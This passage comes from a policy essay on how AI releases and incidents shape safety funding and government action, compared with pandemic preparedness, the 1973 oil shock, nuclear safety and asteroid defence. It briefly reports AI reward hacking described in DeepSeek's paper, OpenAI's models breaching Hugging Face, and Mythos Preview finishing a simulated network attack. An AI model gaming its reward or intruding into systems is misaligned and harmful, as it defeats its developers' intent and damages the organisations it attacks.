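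However, this conclusion applies only to a warning about how bad a disaster would be. An accident could also persuade people that disaster is more likely. That would lower π, the chance of safety, which does not cancel out. If π fell from 80% to 40%, the value AGI must have to make going first worthwhile would double from 12.5 to 25. AGI worth 50 would still set off a race, but AGI worth 20 no longer would.

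R1 was a different kind of warning because it showed Americans that China was close behind. This made the assumption that China would deploy anyway more believable. In Tan's model, a leader can put safety first only while it is confident that its rival is far behind.

Some people who build AI reason this way. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his programming skills within a year. Liu wrote that if he slowed down, other companies' models would end his career anyway, so he had no choice but to join the "cruel arms race".

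### Safety work in China

Chinese safety work grew after R1, though much of the growth had started earlier. We would expect it to have stalled if R1 had simply made China race harder.

At the Paris summit, three weeks after R1's release, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they presented as China's version of a safety institute. Singer and colleagues trace the idea to the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, where leading Chinese experts saw Britain and the United States announce their own institutes. Chinese researchers discussed the idea in public in June 2024, and a slide at a United Nations speech that September used a similar name, so R1 can't have prompted the plan. As of June 2025, the association seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, and it mainly represented China abroad.

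Other early signs of concern also came too soon to be responses to the panic over R1. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January, one of China's top seven officials warned against unrestrained AI competition, according to *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. This was the day after R1's release and almost a week before the panic.

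R1 could have influenced China's later work on AI safety. In September 2025, China's main AI standards body published a second version of its safety framework. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) says this version showed growing concern about misuse of open-source models and loss of control. R1 had made Chinese open models popular around the world, so their misuse was now partly China's problem. But the body had published the first version a year earlier, before R1 came out. In 2026 the body set up a working group on AI safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* names OpenClaw, an open-source agent, rather than R1, as the cause of that year's surge in official attention to the safety of AI agents.

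Concordia AI's paper counts give the best measure of growth. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found an average of nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI over the six months to spring 2024. Concordia AI later counted about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

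The last two counts both come after R1, so the rise from 36 to 57 can't show whether R1 changed anything. If we include the 2024 average, the count grew by roughly 85% a year up to June 2025 and 74% a year after that, which looks more like a steady trend than a response to R1. The comparison is rough, because Concordia may have changed its method and single months vary with conference deadlines. Safety papers at the main international conferences more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, so the rise in China may just be part of a worldwide trend.

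R1 may still have helped by giving researchers something to study. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, but anyone there could download R1 and read its reasoning. DeepSeek's paper describes reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high score without doing what its developers wanted. This happened when DeepSeek used another model to score answers for helpfulness, and performance on difficult reasoning tasks got worse.

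Chinese companies still have small safety teams despite the increase in papers. CMLKevin and Sun (2026) estimate in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that each of the main companies has only 5 to 10 people working on alignment and reducing harm. They run a safety community in China and were looking for donations, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. But even at their upper estimate of 10 people each, six companies would have 60, fewer than the 85 McAleese counted at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

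## Whether later releases drew smaller safety responses

The safety response to a release seems to have depended more on whether the model showed people a specific danger than on how many releases had come before it. The response weakened between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025, as it would if people were getting used to surprising AI systems. But in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview led an American administration that had mocked fears about AI to start reviewing new models before release.

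### Getting used to a stimulus

The habituation claim is that a similar gain in capability draws a smaller safety response each time. It helps to think of the response as two numbers multiplied together:

Response = sensitivity × perceived gain

Habituation is a fall in sensitivity. Suppose one model seems 20 points better than anything before it and leads to ten new grants, while a later model leads to only five. If the later model also seems 20 points better than anything before it, sensitivity has halved, from 0.5 grants per point to 0.25. If it seems only 10 points better, sensitivity hasn't changed. The number of grants falls equally in both cases, so grant counts alone can't show whether habituation occurred.

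In psychology, habituation means responding less to something because it keeps happening, as when someone who lives by a railway stops noticing the trains. Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014), in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, list ten features that earlier research identified. The most relevant to AI are:

- The response fades faster when the stimulus comes more often, and it partly recovers after a break.
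- It also fades faster when the stimulus is weak. A very strong stimulus may cause no noticeable fading.
- Changing the stimulus brings the response back.
- A different stimulus can revive the response to the original one. Psychologists call this dishabituation, and it wears off with repetition.

By analogy, people should soon lose interest in chatbots that improve slightly every few months, but respond strongly to a model with a different kind of ability, such as breaking into computers. With dishabituation, they would then pay more attention to the next ordinary chatbot too. The analogy is loose because these features describe individual animals and people, while a government's response can weaken just because an election has changed who runs it.

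Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured something similar in a large population. For each county and week, they counted the tweets about weather among 2.18 billion posted from the continental United States between 2014 and 2016. People tweeted more about the weather when it was unusually cold or hot for the place and season by 1980s standards. But after more than five consecutive years of the same unusual cold, people no longer remarked on it. Their idea of normal weather seemed to come from the previous two to eight years.

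Moore and colleagues measured the mood of tweets that weren't about the weather to find out whether people had adapted to unusual temperatures or only stopped mentioning them. Unusual temperatures still made these tweets more negative after five to ten years. If the same is true of AI, a fall in news coverage is poor evidence that people have stopped worrying, and no evidence that the risk has fallen.

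If people took five years to get used to advances in AI, they would not yet have fully done so in the three years between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview. It could happen faster because AI companies release models so often. On the other hand, Moore and colleagues, who studied average temperatures, suggest that people may get less used to storms, floods and wildfires than to changes in temperature.

### Four releases compared

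No count of news articles or web searches on AI risk seems to cover GPT-4, o1, GPT-5 and Mythos Preview with the same method. Search data would be especially misleading for GPT-5. *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June* discusses an odd jump in searches for "AI safety" in the summer of 2025. The jump ended five days before GPT-5 came out, so a before-and-after comparison would show a drop that GPT-5 did not cause.

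The table uses cruder measures for the first 90 days after each release.

| Release | Worried that AI will end the human race | Government action linked to the release | New money linked to the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 46% | Britain funds its AI taskforce | £100 million, only partly for safety |
| o1, September 2024 | 36% | None known | None known |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | No matching survey | None known | None known |
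| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No matching survey | US meeting with banks, order on voluntary testing, temporary export controls | $4 million in donations and up to $100 million in credits, from Anthropic |

Crediting GPT-4 with Britain's taskforce is generous, since ChatGPT better explains why Britain created it. The 90-day limit excludes President Biden's executive order, which came 230 days after GPT-4. President Trump signed his order on voluntary testing 56 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. His response was faster than Biden's but weaker, because Biden's order was binding.

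YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans since 2023 how concerned they are that AI would end the human race. In April 2023, 46% were concerned, including 19% who were very concerned and 27% who were somewhat concerned. The total was 43% that November, according to YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), and 36% about 11 weeks after o1's release, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*.

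This decline looks like habituation, but it could also be a sensible change of opinion, since people who had used chatbots for two years without seeing a disaster had some reason to worry less. The surveys also measure how worried people were at the time, not how much a particular release changed their minds.

Concern then rose again. YouGov found more of it later in 2025 than in March, so the rise began before Mythos Preview. By September 2026, 61% of liberals were worried, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives who were worried barely changed, from 45% to 44% (YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*). If new models had alarmed people regardless of their politics, conservatives should have become more worried too. Some of the rise among liberals may be a reaction to a Republican administration that had promoted AI for more than a year.

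### Why GPT-5 drew so little response

GPT-5 disappointed people mainly because they had expected more from it. According to Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, OpenAI had taught the public to expect a much bigger model with each new GPT number, then used the name GPT-5 for a refinement of what it already had. Many commentators concluded that AI was approaching its limits. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said this might be the "best case scenario for AI". But GPT-5 was exactly on trend in METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete.

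Sacks didn't think GPT-5 was a big advance. That makes the perceived gain in the formula small, so GPT-5 is weak evidence that sensitivity had fallen.

Frequent releases also made GPT-5's gain look smaller. *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* points out that o1 and o3 had already made much of the improvement over GPT-4. *OpenAI Releases GPT-5*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, says that GPT-5 looked like a step change when compared directly with GPT-4. The newsletter expected companies to keep releasing improvements continually instead of in big jumps every two years.

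Suppose AI improves by 40 points in two years, and ministers react only when a release seems at least 20 points better than the last. They would react if a company released all of the improvement in one model, but not if it released four models, each 10 points better than the last, even though they are equally sensitive in both cases.

A crowded news agenda can have a similar effect. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken shortly after Mythos Preview. Of these voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Even among those who thought extinction was likely, more than nine in ten chose two other issues. A politician who saw only the 6% figure could conclude that voters were hardly worried about AI.

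The best sign of real habituation is an anecdote. At a congressional hearing reported in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, Representative Dusty Johnson agreed that people might have "become numb to the headlines" about AI's dangers, but then said he suspected the testimony had frightened many of the committee's members. People who ignore headlines may still respond to a detailed warning.

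### The reaction to Mythos Preview

On 20 March 2026, the White House published a plan for AI legislation that aimed to leave companies largely free to build AI as they liked. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 18 days later but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of large banks to discuss the danger. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* (2026) puts the meeting three days after the announcement, but Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* puts it on the day of the announcement.

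Officials could move so fast partly because Anthropic had briefed them before the announcement and a draft blog post about the model had leaked in late March. In Britain, financial regulators and the Treasury began urgent talks with the National Cyber Security Centre, although no law required Anthropic to tell them anything.

By early May the White House was discussing a formal review of new models, an idea that Trump's officials had mocked when Biden tried it. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to theirs. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change to Mythos Preview. The article discloses that its writer's fiancé works at Anthropic, but the sequence of events supports its account.

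The government also had evidence from outside Anthropic, because Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model itself. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up from earlier ones. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step exercise that would take a person about 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

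Finishing the attack probably made a stronger impression than averaging 22 steps instead of 16, though that was a solid improvement. It is easier for a minister to understand that a model can take over a network by itself than to understand what a higher average means.

The White House was under other pressures besides Mythos Preview. GZERO Media mentions voters' fear of losing their jobs and their anger about data centres, which they blame for higher energy bills. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, before the announcement. These pressures help explain why the administration was ready to change its mind, but they had been building for months. They are a weaker explanation for why the first officials to act were responsible for banks and cybersecurity.

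The response to Mythos Preview disproves the idea that every shock draws a smaller response than the one before. Similar gains could still draw smaller responses over time, because Mythos Preview may have been an unusually large gain. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that trend. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* notes that this could be a new trend or a one-time jump. Psychologists would also expect people who had stopped noticing better chatbots to respond strongly to a stimulus this different.

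### From testing to export controls and back

The administration's new interest in safety was real but erratic. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the following sequence, which mostly concerned two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump's order asks companies to submit models for testing 30 days before release, reportedly cut from 90 after lobbying |
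| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| 13 June | Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government allows Mythos 5 for selected American companies and agencies |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the restrictions |

The ban was temporary, lasting 18 days. It was partly meant to keep advanced AI away from China, and it also shut out foreign safety institutes and allies who wanted to test the models or repair their own software, so it is hard to count as a safety measure. Chatham House adds that blocking a model just before release does not slow the development of the next one.

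Members of Congress from both parties asked what legal basis the ban had. Representative Lori Trahan complained that officials were deciding who could use new models with "No law. No process. No oversight", according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

Voluntary testing lasted longer. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the White House had sent draft standards to the frontier labs by 27 July. It had also announced Gold Eagle, a Treasury-led centre required by Trump's June order, to coordinate repairs to software flaws that AI finds. However, the director of CAISI, the American testing institute, left in July after only three months. In September, advocacy groups were still asking the White House to publish the details of its testing framework, without which outsiders could not judge how strict it was.

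The response to OpenAI's next models may be an example of dishabituation. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners for about two weeks while CAISI did more tests. Less than a year earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-5 to the public without such a delay. Officials seem to have become more cautious about new models in general, though GPT-5.6 also raised cybersecurity concerns of its own.

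### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July 2026. This was an incident as well as a display of ability, because another company suffered a real intrusion. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that the models were its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

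There was a lot of official activity that month, but the dates, mostly from Lau and colleagues, show that the incident could not have caused some of it.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Could the incident have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July | The White House announces Gold Eagle | No |
| 17 July | Bloomberg reports plans for a watchdog to vet new models | Very unlikely, one day after the disclosure |
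| 21 July | Senator Mark Warner introduces a bill on testing models and reporting incidents | Perhaps the timing |
| 23 July | Two House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Possibly |
| 31 July | Watchdog groups ask Congress to investigate | Yes |
| September | Senator Josh Hawley plans an investigation | Yes |

Warner introduced his bill on the day of OpenAI's admission, so his staff had almost certainly drafted it earlier. The Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down, came a week after Hugging Face's disclosure. That is enough time to write a short bill, but Representative Ted Lieu, one of its sponsors, may already have had the idea. Hawley's investigation is the clearest effect, since he sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack.

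People also used the incident to support opposite policies, so the attention it drew did not bring agreement, which is what Birkland found with school shootings. Nvidia and other companies cited it as a reason to keep AI models freely available, because Hugging Face had contained the attack with the help of an open Chinese model. Lieu wanted stronger controls over the most powerful systems.

### Does danger matter more than ability?

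GPT-5 and Mythos Preview are the best comparison because they came out only eight months apart, under the same president. GPT-5 was better at a wide range of tasks and reassured the White House. Mythos Preview showed that AI could threaten banks, and the White House reversed its policy. This supports the view that governments respond more to demonstrated danger than to general ability, though the two models also differed in how big an advance they seemed to be.

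GPT-4 is a partial exception because it helped turn Britain's taskforce towards safety without causing a famous accident. Its general ability may have been enough to prompt a response in 2023 because it was new, which would fit the idea that people grew used to such advances. Biden and Sunak were also more willing to act on AI risk in 2023 than Trump was in 2025.

OpenAI's Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is another test case. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently the same day, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), but he is very unlikely to have written it in response. A week later, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) described lawmakers' growing fear that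 developers were losing control of AI. It attributed this fear to the recent cyberattacks and to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, and didn't mention Astra.

People familiar with the negotiations said Coxon's warning was the main motive for a safety bill that senators from both parties were preparing, even though it had demonstrated no new ability or danger. They may have overstated the effect of that week's biggest story, since Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face breach had already made his warning easier to believe. By the end of September, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

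The danger that became visible in 2026 explains the change in American policy much better than it explains the growth in grants, which was already well under way in 2025.

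## Pandemic preparedness and other fields funded after shocks

AI safety is too young to show what happens to a field 20 years after a shock enlarges it, but pandemic preparedness has a longer record. The United States has reacted to at least six outbreaks or attacks since 2001, and most of the emergency money was gone within a few years. The preparedness grants that Congress created after the anthrax letters of 2001 still exist, at less than half their original value. Energy research did worse after the 1973 oil shock, while the nuclear industry's safety institute and NASA's search for dangerous asteroids did better.

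### Panic and neglect

The World Bank set up the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness in November 2016, after the Ebola and Zika epidemics, to study how countries pay for pandemic preparedness. *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (2017), the group's report, argued that governments spend heavily on a serious outbreak, then stop funding preparedness when news coverage fades. This resembles Downs's issue-attention cycle but is more pessimistic about budgets.

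The group's explanation is that when preparedness succeeds, nothing happens, so a health minister has no visible result to point to when other departments want the money. The group thought that countries with a reasonably good health system could prepare better for less than $1 per person a year, so cost alone doesn't explain the neglect.

*Follow the money*, a study of international health funding, gives some evidence against the diagnosis. It found that funders paid out over $165 billion for preparedness and related health work between 2016 and 2022, at a fairly steady rate. But only about half of this money matched the categories the World Health Organization uses to judge preparedness, and the largest category was immunisation. The data start two years after the Ebola epidemic began, so they can't show how much Ebola raised spending.

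Health aid has since fallen steeply. Devpolicy's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025) cites an estimate of $39.1 billion for 2025, less than half the 2021 peak. Most of that aid is for ordinary health care, and donors were cutting aid in general, so the fall isn't a direct measure of interest in pandemics. It does hurt the countries least able to fund themselves. Advanced economies spend over 30 times as much per person on preparedness as low-income countries, according to the OECD's *The latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at* (2026).

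### Emergency money and regular budgets

To test the diagnosis, we need to separate emergency money from the regular budgets that pay for staff and laboratories in years without an emergency. The table does this for the United States. The emergency figures from 2009 onwards come from the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026), and much of the last column comes from *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID-19*, a history of the field by Sharfstein and Lurie (2023).

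| Shock | New money | What lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | $2.9 billion in January 2002 | Yearly grants to states and hospitals |
| SARS, 2003 | Little for natural outbreaks | Research that later helped with COVID-19 vaccines |
| H5N1 bird flu, 2005 | Hundreds of millions for flu vaccines | A federal agency that develops vaccines and drugs |
| H1N1 flu, 2009 | $2.0 billion through the CDC | No major new policy |
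| Ebola, 2014 | $1.8 billion for the CDC | The vaccine coalition CEPI |
| Zika, 2016 | $394 million for the CDC | A CDC reserve fund, created in 2018 |
| COVID-19, 2020 | $25.2 billion for the CDC, and over $40 billion more that it administered | A disease forecasting centre and the international Pandemic Fund |

(The CDC is the main American public health agency. The $2.9 billion, from *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, covers the whole government.)

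Emergency money dominated some years but made up a small part of the total. Three federal programmes awarded $21.2 billion to states and other jurisdictions from 2002 to 2017, and $18.4 billion of it came from regular budgets, according to *Infectious Disease Threats* (2018), a report by GAO, the US government's auditor. In 2009, however, H1N1 money made up 66% of the awards in the largest programme. Congress kept funding the programmes throughout, and the "neglect" was a slow decline in regular awards, from $1.4 billion in 2003 to $1.0 billion in 2017, a loss of over 40% after inflation.

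The largest programme, Public Health Emergency Preparedness, pays state and local health departments to plan for emergencies, track diseases and run laboratories. The table shows its regular budget in 2023 dollars, adjusted for consumer prices. The 2002 and 2013 figures, which include some smaller programmes, come from Sell and Watson (2013), *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*. The 2003 and 2023 figures come from Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2024), and the 2025 figure comes from the 2026 edition.

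| Budget year | Regular funding | In 2023 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2002, after the anthrax letters | $940 million | $1,590 million |
| 2003, the year of SARS | $918 million | $1,520 million |
| 2013, four years after H1N1 | $666 million | $870 million |
| 2023, three years after COVID-19 began | $735 million | $735 million |
| 2025 | $735 million | About $700 million |

The programme did not exist before the anthrax letters, so most of the $700 million is still due to that shock 24 years later. But the programme's funding is worth 56% less than in 2002, despite H1N1, Ebola, Zika and COVID-19, which killed more than a million Americans.

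Federal biodefence funding as a whole lasted better. Annual spending was well under $1 billion before the anthrax letters. Sell and Watson count $5.8 billion of civilian spending in 2006 and $5.6 billion in 2012, a fall of 16% after inflation. Most of the later money went to programmes that also had other uses, such as basic research on infectious diseases, which gave more people a reason to defend them.

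US federal funding for health security was falling again soon after Ebola. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, estimated that it would drop by almost $800 million in 2017, to $12.9 billion. They pointed out that no government office tracks the total, so some cuts can go unnoticed.

### After COVID-19

COVID-19 had surprisingly little effect on the CDC's regular budget. Trust for America's Health (2024) reports that, in 2024 dollars, the budget was $9.34 billion in 2020, approved by Congress before the pandemic, and $9.17 billion in 2024. The group campaigns for more public health spending, so it has a reason to choose comparisons that make funding look low. But the Congressional Research Service also describes the budget as roughly flat since 2023, after two years of increases that inflation partly offset.

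Emergency money paid for capacity that the regular budget could not maintain. The CDC's programme for sequencing viruses and bacteria received over $1.7 billion in 2021, while its regular funding was $40 million a year. Health departments hired staff with five-year grants that end in November 2027. In 2023, Congress took back about $13.2 billion of emergency funding from health agencies.

Temporary spending can have lasting benefits. Sharfstein and Lurie explain that research after SARS helped scientists identify a vaccine target on the virus that causes COVID-19, and that fear of a flu pandemic had sped up the development of mRNA vaccines. Knowledge remains after its funding ends, unlike trained disease investigators, who have to be paid every year.

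Some funds also continue to exist with almost no money in them. The CDC's reserve fund had $541.3 million available in March 2026, while the older Public Health Emergency Fund had $56,508. Congress had added nothing to the older fund for many years.

The international bodies have had mixed fortunes:

- **The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility**, an insurance scheme that the World Bank set up after Ebola, paid out about $196 million for COVID-19 and closed in 2021.
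- **CEPI**, which funds vaccines against diseases that could cause epidemics, started in January 2017 with about $460 million. It is still running, but in 2022 it raised just over $1.5 billion of the $3.5 billion it had asked for.
- **The Pandemic Fund**, which helps poorer countries prepare, opened in 2022. Donors had promised it roughly $3 billion by late 2024, while the World Bank and the World Health Organization had estimated a shortfall of about $10.5 billion every year.

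The American preparedness grants may face their largest cut yet. President Trump's budget request for 2027 would reduce the grants to health departments from $735 million to $350 million, according to NACCHO, an association of local health officials. It would also end the companion programme for hospitals (ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request Highlights*). Congress can reject the cuts, and in 2026 it kept both programmes at their existing level, including $240 million for hospitals (ASPR's *FY2026 Operating Plan* (2026)).

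### Oil, reactors and asteroids

Three other fields show how different the outcomes can be. The figures below are rounded, and those for energy research allow for inflation.

| Field | Before the shock | Soon after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government energy research (1974 = 100) | 100 | Over 300 in the late 1970s | About 100 in the late 1990s |
| INPO, the nuclear industry's safety institute | Did not exist | Opened within nine months | About 400 staff and $100 million a year in 2010 |
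| NASA planetary defence | $4 million in 2009, $20 million in 2012 | $40 million in 2014 | $150 million in 2019 |

In October 1973, Arab oil producers cut supplies to the United States and several of its allies, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. The US government greatly expanded its research on solar power, synthetic fuels, nuclear power and saving energy. A second oil shock in 1979 sustained this funding for a while. But President Ronald Reagan, who took office in 1981, thought private companies should do much of this work, and oil prices collapsed in 1986. That year Congress closed the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which it had created six years earlier.

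The Department of Energy, created in 1977, survived even though Reagan had promised to abolish it. A count of institutions would therefore not show most of the decline in research.

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979 led to a more durable response. American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Its inspectors visit every plant, compare it with the best in the industry and report privately to the company's chief executive. INPO's members pay for it, so it doesn't depend on Congress for funding.

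Reactors also became more reliable. In the early 1980s, a typical American plant produced about 63% of its maximum output and had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2010, plants produced about 90%, and most had no such shutdowns in a year. Not all of this improvement was due to INPO, because the government also tightened its rules after the accident and companies closed some of their worst reactors.

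In February 2013, an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured around 1,500 people, mostly through broken glass. NASA's budget for finding and tracking such objects doubled by 2014, but it had already grown fivefold in the three years before the explosion, partly because President Barack Obama wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid. Comparing only the 2012 and 2019 budgets would therefore overstate the explosion's effect.

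Much of the increase in funding after 2016 went to particular spacecraft. One of them, DART, deliberately hit a small asteroid in 2022 and changed its orbit. Spacecraft budgets rise and fall with construction, so high spending in one year doesn't mean that NASA will keep spending as much.

### What kept the money coming

| | State preparedness grants | Energy research | INPO | Planetary defence |
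|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated revenue | No | No | Members' fees | No |
| Legal mandate | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Industry with reasons to pay | No | Weak when oil was cheap | Yes | No |
| Professional workforce | Thousands of local staff | Large | Yes | Small |
| Repeated reminders | Many | Until oil became cheap | Few but serious | Several |
| Result | Lost over half its value | Fell back to its starting level | Lasted | Grew |

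Repeated reminders clearly aren't enough to sustain funding, since the state grants had the most reminders and still shrank. Each new outbreak may have made the regular budget easier to neglect, because Congress showed that it would provide emergency money when necessary. But American health officials told GAO that this money could take up to four months to reach states after Congress had approved it.

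A legal mandate seems to protect a programme's existence better than its size. NASA's mandate may be more useful than most because it includes a target that anyone can check. In 2005, Congress told the agency to find 90% of nearby asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020. NASA missed the deadline by a long way, which gave the asteroid programme's supporters a simple argument for a new space telescope. The programme was also cheap to protect because it took up less than 1% of NASA's budget in 2019.

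Dedicated revenue can be lost if the law behind it changes. In 2010, Congress created the Prevention and Public Health Fund with a permanent yearly income that was supposed to reach $2 billion by 2015. Later Congresses repeatedly used the fund to pay for other things. According to Trust for America's Health, the fund will lose $12.95 billion of the $33 billion originally planned for 2013 to 2029, or 39%. INPO's income is safer because the companies that provide it also benefit from it.

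Those companies had unusually strong reasons to pay. The political scientist Joseph Rees called them "hostages of each other", since a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. Federal law also makes every reactor owner contribute if an accident at any reactor costs more than that reactor's own insurance covers. The industry's insurer bases its premiums partly on INPO's ratings, so the owner of a badly run plant pays more even without an accident.

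A professional workforce can preserve knowledge and argue for its own budget, but it can't easily survive without funding. Preparedness grants wholly or partly paid for nearly 6,000 state and local staff by 2024, after two decades of erosion. Sharfstein and Lurie describe preparedness offices with closets full of expensive new computers while other parts of the same health department lost funding every year. A sudden grant is easier to spend on equipment than on staff who will still need salaries after it ends.

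All these comparisons are biased by the choice of famous cases. INPO and planetary defence are well known partly because they lasted, and people seldom write histories of shocks that produced nothing. Sharfstein and Lurie's account helps correct for this because it includes disappointing responses. They judge that five of the nine emergencies they cover from 2001 to 2020 led to no major change in American preparedness: H1N1, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Fukushima nuclear accident, Ebola and Zika.

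Deepwater Horizon shows that a disaster and a good model to copy are not always enough to produce a body like INPO. After the 2010 spill, a presidential commission recommended that the oil industry create an independent safety body modelled on INPO. The industry founded the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but placed it inside its own lobbying organisation, the American Petroleum Institute, and the centre had much less authority over companies than INPO has.

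### How far AI safety resembles these fields

Most of these shocks, such as anthrax attacks, reactor accidents and viral outbreaks, were harms, and they didn't generate revenue that could fund something more dangerous. ChatGPT alarmed people, but it also attracted millions of customers and a great deal of investment, which can pay for more capable AI. A capability shock can therefore make the safety field grow while the problem grows faster. For example, if a country spends $1 on AI safety for every $100 on making AI more capable, and a shock doubles safety spending but triples capability spending, safety's share of the total falls by about a third.

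The oil shock is the closest match in this respect. Expensive oil encouraged governments to research alternatives, but it also made drilling in Alaska and the North Sea more profitable. The new supply helped bring prices down, which removed much of the reason for the research. Commercial success is unlikely to make AI safety seem unnecessary in the same way, since revenue from each successful model funds a stronger one. It could still reduce political support for restrictions, because more voters and companies would depend on the product.

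AI also differs from an outbreak in that the danger doesn't go away by itself. The US government withdrew funding for a Zika vaccine when the epidemic subsided. A model that can break into computer networks keeps that ability, and a competitor usually matches it within months. AI safety therefore has a better chance than pandemic preparedness of avoiding the neglect phase, as long as people don't get used to the danger.

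The comparison with INPO is less encouraging. American electricity companies in 1979 mostly had regional monopolies, so they could share safety information without losing customers to each other. They could also usually recover the cost from their customers. Frontier labs compete for the same customers, researchers and investors, so one lab may gain from another's accident. Nor does each lab's future yet depend on how the others behave. When the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, the order did not cover competitors' models.

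Labs pay for their own safety teams, as electricity companies paid for safety staff at their plants, but their joint effort is much smaller than INPO. The Frontier Model Forum's research fund was just over $10 million in total, about a tenth of what INPO spent in one year. A law that made all labs share the cost of one lab's accident would put them in a position closer to that of the reactor owners and give insurers a reason to inspect them.

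AI safety has a growing professional workforce, and about three-quarters of MATS alumni stay in the field. But most of the field's money comes from a few donors rather than from a law or an industry levy. Their multi-year grants only postpone the end of funding that health departments face in November 2027. Redwood and Epoch AI will face it in 2028 or 2029.
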